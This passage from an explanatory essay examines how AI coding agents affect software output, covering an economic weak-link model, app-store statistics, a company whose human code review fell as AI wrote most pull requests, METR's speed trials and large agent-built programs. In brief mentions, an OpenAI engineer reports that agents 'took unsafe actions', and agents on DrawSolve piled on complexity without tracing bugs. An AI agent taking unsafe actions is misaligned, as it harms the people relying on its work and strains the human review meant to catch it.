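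These figures are also averages of each developer's percentage increase, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Agents working alongside programmers raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active, so the total amount of coding grew by less than the averages suggest.

### The weak-link model

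By Brooks's arithmetic, a tool that speeds up only part of the work leaves the rest to set the pace. Economists call the slow part a weak link. Demirer and colleagues model software as a chain of stages, from lines of code to releases, where each stage combines what the previous stage produced with further work, such as reviewing it. If the previous stage produces x times as much and the further work stays the same, the output of the stage grows by a factor of

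(θx^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight on the input from the previous stage. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. If σ is close to zero, the two are needed together, like left and right shoes, and extra code adds almost nothing without extra review. If σ is 1 or more, enough code can make up for any shortage of review. The team estimates σ at 0.25, which is fairly close to the first case.

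As an illustration, take a single stage and give the two ingredients equal weight. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3, and

output = (0.5x⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3)

If AI produces 2.8 times as much code, output rises by a factor of only 1.24. If it produces an unlimited amount, x⁻³ shrinks to zero and output rises by a factor of 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Almost all of the possible gain has already occurred, so a much better code-writing machine would add very little.

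The weight that fits the data best is 0.75, and five more stages follow the writing of code. The team fitted the model to autocomplete alone, since autocomplete helps only with writing code. Starting from the 228% increase in lines, the fitted model gives increases of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% at the later stages. The measured increases were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. With the same values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Agents working alongside programmers raised releases by 20%, which supports the team's view that agents also help with later stages. The limit therefore applies to tools that only write code, and it rises as agents take over more of the later stages.

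The economists call their model highly stylised. It assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before, although a programmer who types less has more time to review. Its good fit also doesn't show which input is scarce, because the model would fit just as well if reviewers had plenty of time and users didn't want new versions more often.

### New apps and their users

To find out whether the extra software reaches anyone, Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in several online stores. They also added up the ratings or downloads each month's new programs received in their first three months.

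| Store | New programs a month, earlier | New programs a month, spring 2026 | Share of new programs with almost no users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 | rose from 79% to 86% |
| Google Play | about 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 | rose slightly |
| Chrome Web Store | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 | rose from 18% to 31% |

"Almost no users" means fewer than ten ratings in Apple's store and fewer than ten downloads in Chrome's. Total use of the new programs did not rise in any of the stores. On SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, even the number of new programs did not rise.

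Later figures for Apple's store show a similar pattern. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) cites estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower of about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 figure is about 93,000 a month, close to the economists' count. The yearly number had once been as low as 420,000, according to TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps*. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that downloads rose by just 2% in the same six months of 2026.

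Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have done little for the public. Total use would have risen if the new apps had included a few great successes, or thousands of niche apps with small but loyal audiences. If people had instead switched from old apps to new ones that suited them better, total use could have stayed the same, but more of the new apps should have reached at least a handful of ratings.

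That last step is the weakest, because most people never rate an app. The choir's seating program would count as a failure by this measure, however much time it saved, and the three housemates have no reason to publish their bill-splitting app. The study also leaves out the software that companies write for their own use, and tools such as Replit and Lovable, which mainly serve non-developers. It is good evidence about the market for published apps, but we can learn little from it about whether personal software has caught on.

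### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines internal work at a mid-sized software company through the records of 802 developers. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use as much AI as they liked.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them. The announcement changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing, doubling after about nine months. After allowing for everything else that changed at the company in the same months, He and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied output by roughly 1.5. They are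 more confident that AI raised output than of how much, because developers chose when to start using it.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people were not simply cutting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target. New features roughly doubled, and bug fixes rose 2.6 times. The records don't show whether the fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had just introduced.

Code review came under strain because the company had three times as many pull requests as before but only 50% more people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Spending on Claude Code, the agent most of the developers used, rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month, so AI fees per pull request rose more than tenfold.

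The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise, though one would expect less human review to let through more bad changes that developers later undo. This is mildly reassuring, but a security hole can sit in a program for years before anybody finds it, and when code slowly becomes harder to maintain, nobody has a reason to undo a particular change. Human review may have been less essential than it is in the weak-link model, or the company may be accumulating problems that will appear later.

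Other organisations show a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for those that did was typically eight percentage points lower, although this gap disappears if the figures are weighted by contributor. Human review fell below 30% among what the study calls "fleet operators", whose work shows the strongest signs of automation. But they were already reviewing only about half of their pull requests at the start of 2024, before agents were in use.

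### Whether AI makes programmers faster

A doubling of output is hard to reconcile with the best-known experiment on AI and programming. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed AI had made them faster, overestimating the time it saved by about 40 percentage points.

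The age of the code may partly explain why the two results differ. METR's developers were working on large, mature projects with the tools of early 2025. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by about 44% in code collections begun since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This fits Naur's view that much of what a programmer needs to know about an old program is never in its text. However, the newer collections also used more modern programming languages, which may suit the models better.

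METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. Ten people from the first trial returned and were now about 18% faster with AI, while the new recruits were 4% faster. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

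METR also surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was asked. The difference is plausible, given Redwood's point about how easily AI produces work of little value. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could find public results for two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge these gains, reported the smallest gains of any group.

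### Large programs built by agents

Averages are a poor guide to what agents can do at their best. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for C, the language used for the core of the Linux operating system. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the video game Doom and a working Linux for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

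Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he did a lot to make it possible. He put most of his effort into tests, because an agent given a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. When the agents started on Linux, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then had GCC, an established compiler, build most of Linux and left a random selection of files to Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to be in those files, so each agent could work on a different bug. This clever method depended on having a finished compiler to compare with.

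The new compiler has serious defects. It needs GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, its own tools for the last steps of building a program were still buggy, and the programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and mostly failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked. This looks like the decline of the compiler in Naur's essay, though it took days instead of ten years. Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison, he called it "a competent textbook implementation" and compared it to the work of a strong undergraduate team.

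Later projects are larger, and some are in commercial use. In November 2026 Brian Yang of OpenAI told a conference that agents had written all the code for the product that places advertisements in ChatGPT. The talk's title, as listed in InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), refers to lessons from building "a $100M product in six weeks". People still reviewed the pull requests, in batches, and the team relied on several layers of tests and on sandboxes, closed environments where an agent's mistakes do no harm. Yang said that agents still wrote sloppy code and took unsafe actions, and he advised other companies to adopt the method gradually. OpenAI sells the agents it used, so it has a strong incentive to present the project as a success, but the product shows that agents can write software a business depends on.

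The most ambitious public project is probably ArtCraft, a set of free programs that imitate Adobe's design software and Microsoft Office. A small team started it with coding agents at the end of September 2026. Rupture Brief Tech's *Coding Agents Wrote ArtCraft's First Code Before Outsiders Took Over* (2026) summarises a study of ArtCraft's records by Dominik Sobania and Martin Briesch. Within six weeks, the first seven programs averaged about half a million lines of code, and about 300 people had contributed to each. Popular projects from before AI took around three years to attract that many contributors.

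Between 30% and 40% of ArtCraft's commits and pull requests were bug fixes. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many bugs remain, since any six-week-old program needs many fixes. The 300 people are contributors, so their number doesn't show how many designers have stopped using Photoshop. The half a million lines of code could reflect waste as easily as achievement.

One person can now attempt a very large program with AI agents. Repocharts' *A Mechanical Engineer Quit Big Tech to Build With AI Agents* (2026) describes a hardware designer with 23 years' experience who had previously written only small calculators. In five months he built DrawSolve, a program of over 300,000 lines that takes a sketch of a mechanical problem and works out the physics. He found that agents would design elaborate schemes without checking whether the data they needed existed, and would add complexity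 instead of finding the cause of a bug. He had to correct them constantly on the program's original core. He also worked 100-hour weeks, more than 2,000 hours in total. Anna's bill-splitting app, which took five hours, was a different kind of project, and his case is poor evidence that anyone can produce a large program by describing it.

For both the compiler and ArtCraft, other people had already done most of what Brooks called the essential work, which matters for the dispute about understanding. C has a written standard, thousands of tests and a finished compiler to compare with, and Adobe's software shows what a drawing program should do. DrawSolve had no such model to copy, and the agents needed an expert working with them. Three projects can't establish a rule, but they fit the view that agents are strongest where somebody has already decided what the program should do.

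### Why more code has not meant more use

Sceptics can reasonably ask why users have noticed so little if agents write so much. One possible answer is that the models have been too limited. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on its earliest adopters rose sharply after the release of a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Those people had been using the tool for months, so the earlier models had probably been holding them back. But that effect was on commits, and better models have not yet visibly affected how much people use new apps.

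The explanation the economists favour is human review and the other work people do before a release. Review by colleagues can account for only part of the gap, because it starts when somebody opens a pull request. For agents working alongside programmers, the gain had already shrunk by then, from 741% in lines of code to 65% in pull requests. Some of that earlier drop comes from programmers checking or discarding an agent's work themselves, and some comes from agents writing more lines than a job needs.

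Review is also hard to separate from the limits of the models, since people read an agent's code because the agent makes mistakes. A sceptic could therefore say that the models' lack of understanding causes the human bottleneck. This is partly right, but people also review one another's code, both to find errors and to keep track of what a program does. Some delays come from habit. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that companies still use routines designed before AI. He expects AI to relieve many of the bottlenecks, except where the work depends on technical or institutional knowledge, which includes much of what Naur thought programmers carry in their heads.

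Weak demand best explains why nobody downloads many of the new apps in the app stores. These apps have already passed through every stage of production, so a shortage of reviewers can't be the reason. People have limited time to spend on their phones, and most already have apps for common needs such as checking the weather. Some of the new apps are surely bad, and some good ones are hard to find among 90,000 others that month. But a person asked for each app, and even a flawless programmer given the same requests would have built apps that nobody needed. An unwanted app therefore reflects the judgement of the person who requested it at least as much as the model's.

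These results may change with time. The statistics on developers and app stores all predate GPT-6 Astra, and the economists' sample of people adopting agents ends in December 2025. Even a company that ordered its staff to double their output and put no limit on their AI use took ten months to reach that target. Successful apps also tend to improve through several rounds of user complaints, and three months is a short time for that. If delay is the main reason total use of new apps has stayed roughly flat, it should start to climb during 2027. If the main reason is a lack of demand, use will remain flat or nearly so however good the models become, and any benefit will have to come from companies' internal systems or small programs that never reach a store.
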